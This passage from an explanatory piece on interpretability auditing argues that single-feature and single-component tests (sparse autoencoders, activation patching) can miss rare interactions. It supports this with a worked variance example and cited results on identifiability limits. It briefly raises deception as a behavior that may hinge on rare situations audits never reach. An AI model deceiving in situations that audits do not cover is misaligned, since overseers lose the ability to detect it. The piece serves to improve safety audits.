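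Testing features that often occur together may not be a good way to find the strongest interactions. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder that reconstructs a network's activity from features and also from products of two or three features. For example, "star" and "coffee" together can produce a pattern for the company Starbucks that neither produces alone. The strength of these learned interactions had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the features occurred together. These interactions affect how the autoencoder reconstructs the activity, not what the network does, so co-occurrence could be a better predictor of interactions that affect behavior.

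The search would also shrink if interactions rarely involved more than two components. In the 18 settings, adding pairs made the predicted order of the combinations nearly perfect, which is encouraging. Koromilas and colleagues found that 64 shared directions captured most of the interactions in their autoencoder, so they didn't need to give every possible pair of features its own numbers, which would be impractical. If that also held for behavior, an auditor could study a few general patterns instead of trillions of separate pairs. Software testers can limit their search because the failures they have counted needed at most six conditions, but nobody has shown such a limit for neural networks.

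### Why averages hide rare combinations

A low additivity residual describes the average combination, and a dangerous combination may be far from average. Suppose each of 16 features adds 1 to a harm score when it is on, and one particular combination of eight features adds an extra 10. If the features switch on and off at random, the separate effects have a variance of 16 × ¼ = 4. The extra harm occurs in one combination out of 65,536, so it adds only about

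10² / 65,536 ≈ 0.0015

to the variance. The residual is then 0.0015 / 4, or about 0.04%. By this measure the system is 99.96% additive, yet its worst combination scores 18 when the sum of the parts is 8. A sample of 384 combinations would include it about 0.6% of the time.

Feature selection makes this worse. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* examines the 16 most active features on each prompt, which suits its purpose of explaining ordinary behavior. But the experiment would almost never include a combination of two features that are each active on 1 prompt in 10,000.

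These studies also measured behaviors that the models perform constantly, such as name completion and grammar. Training gave the models many opportunities to learn to handle slight variations in these tasks smoothly. We don't know whether the effects of individual components would add up as well for deception, because none of the studies measured a behavior that depends on a rare situation.

Testing one component at a time has a further limit that more data can't remove. Suppose a score depends on two components through a formula that includes every term up to third degree, such as a, b², ab and a²b, and so has 10 adjustable numbers. Kadu and colleagues prove that if one component passes its output to the next linearly, patching each alone can determine only 7 of the 10, leaving 30% unknown. With five components, it determines only 16 of 56, leaving 71% unknown. For each unknown number, two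 different mechanisms can give identical results in every single-component test.

Single patching misses the interaction completely only when the connection is idealized. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, it always provided some information about the missing terms, but the information was usually weak. Patching both components together made the expected interaction more than ten times as visible in 171 of the runs.

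The method can identify such gaps before anyone looks at the model's output, because it uses only the internal states that an experiment reaches. An auditor could use it to report both the test result and which interactions the tests could detect. If the tests never put two components into the relevant states together, finding no interaction between them would be no evidence of safety.
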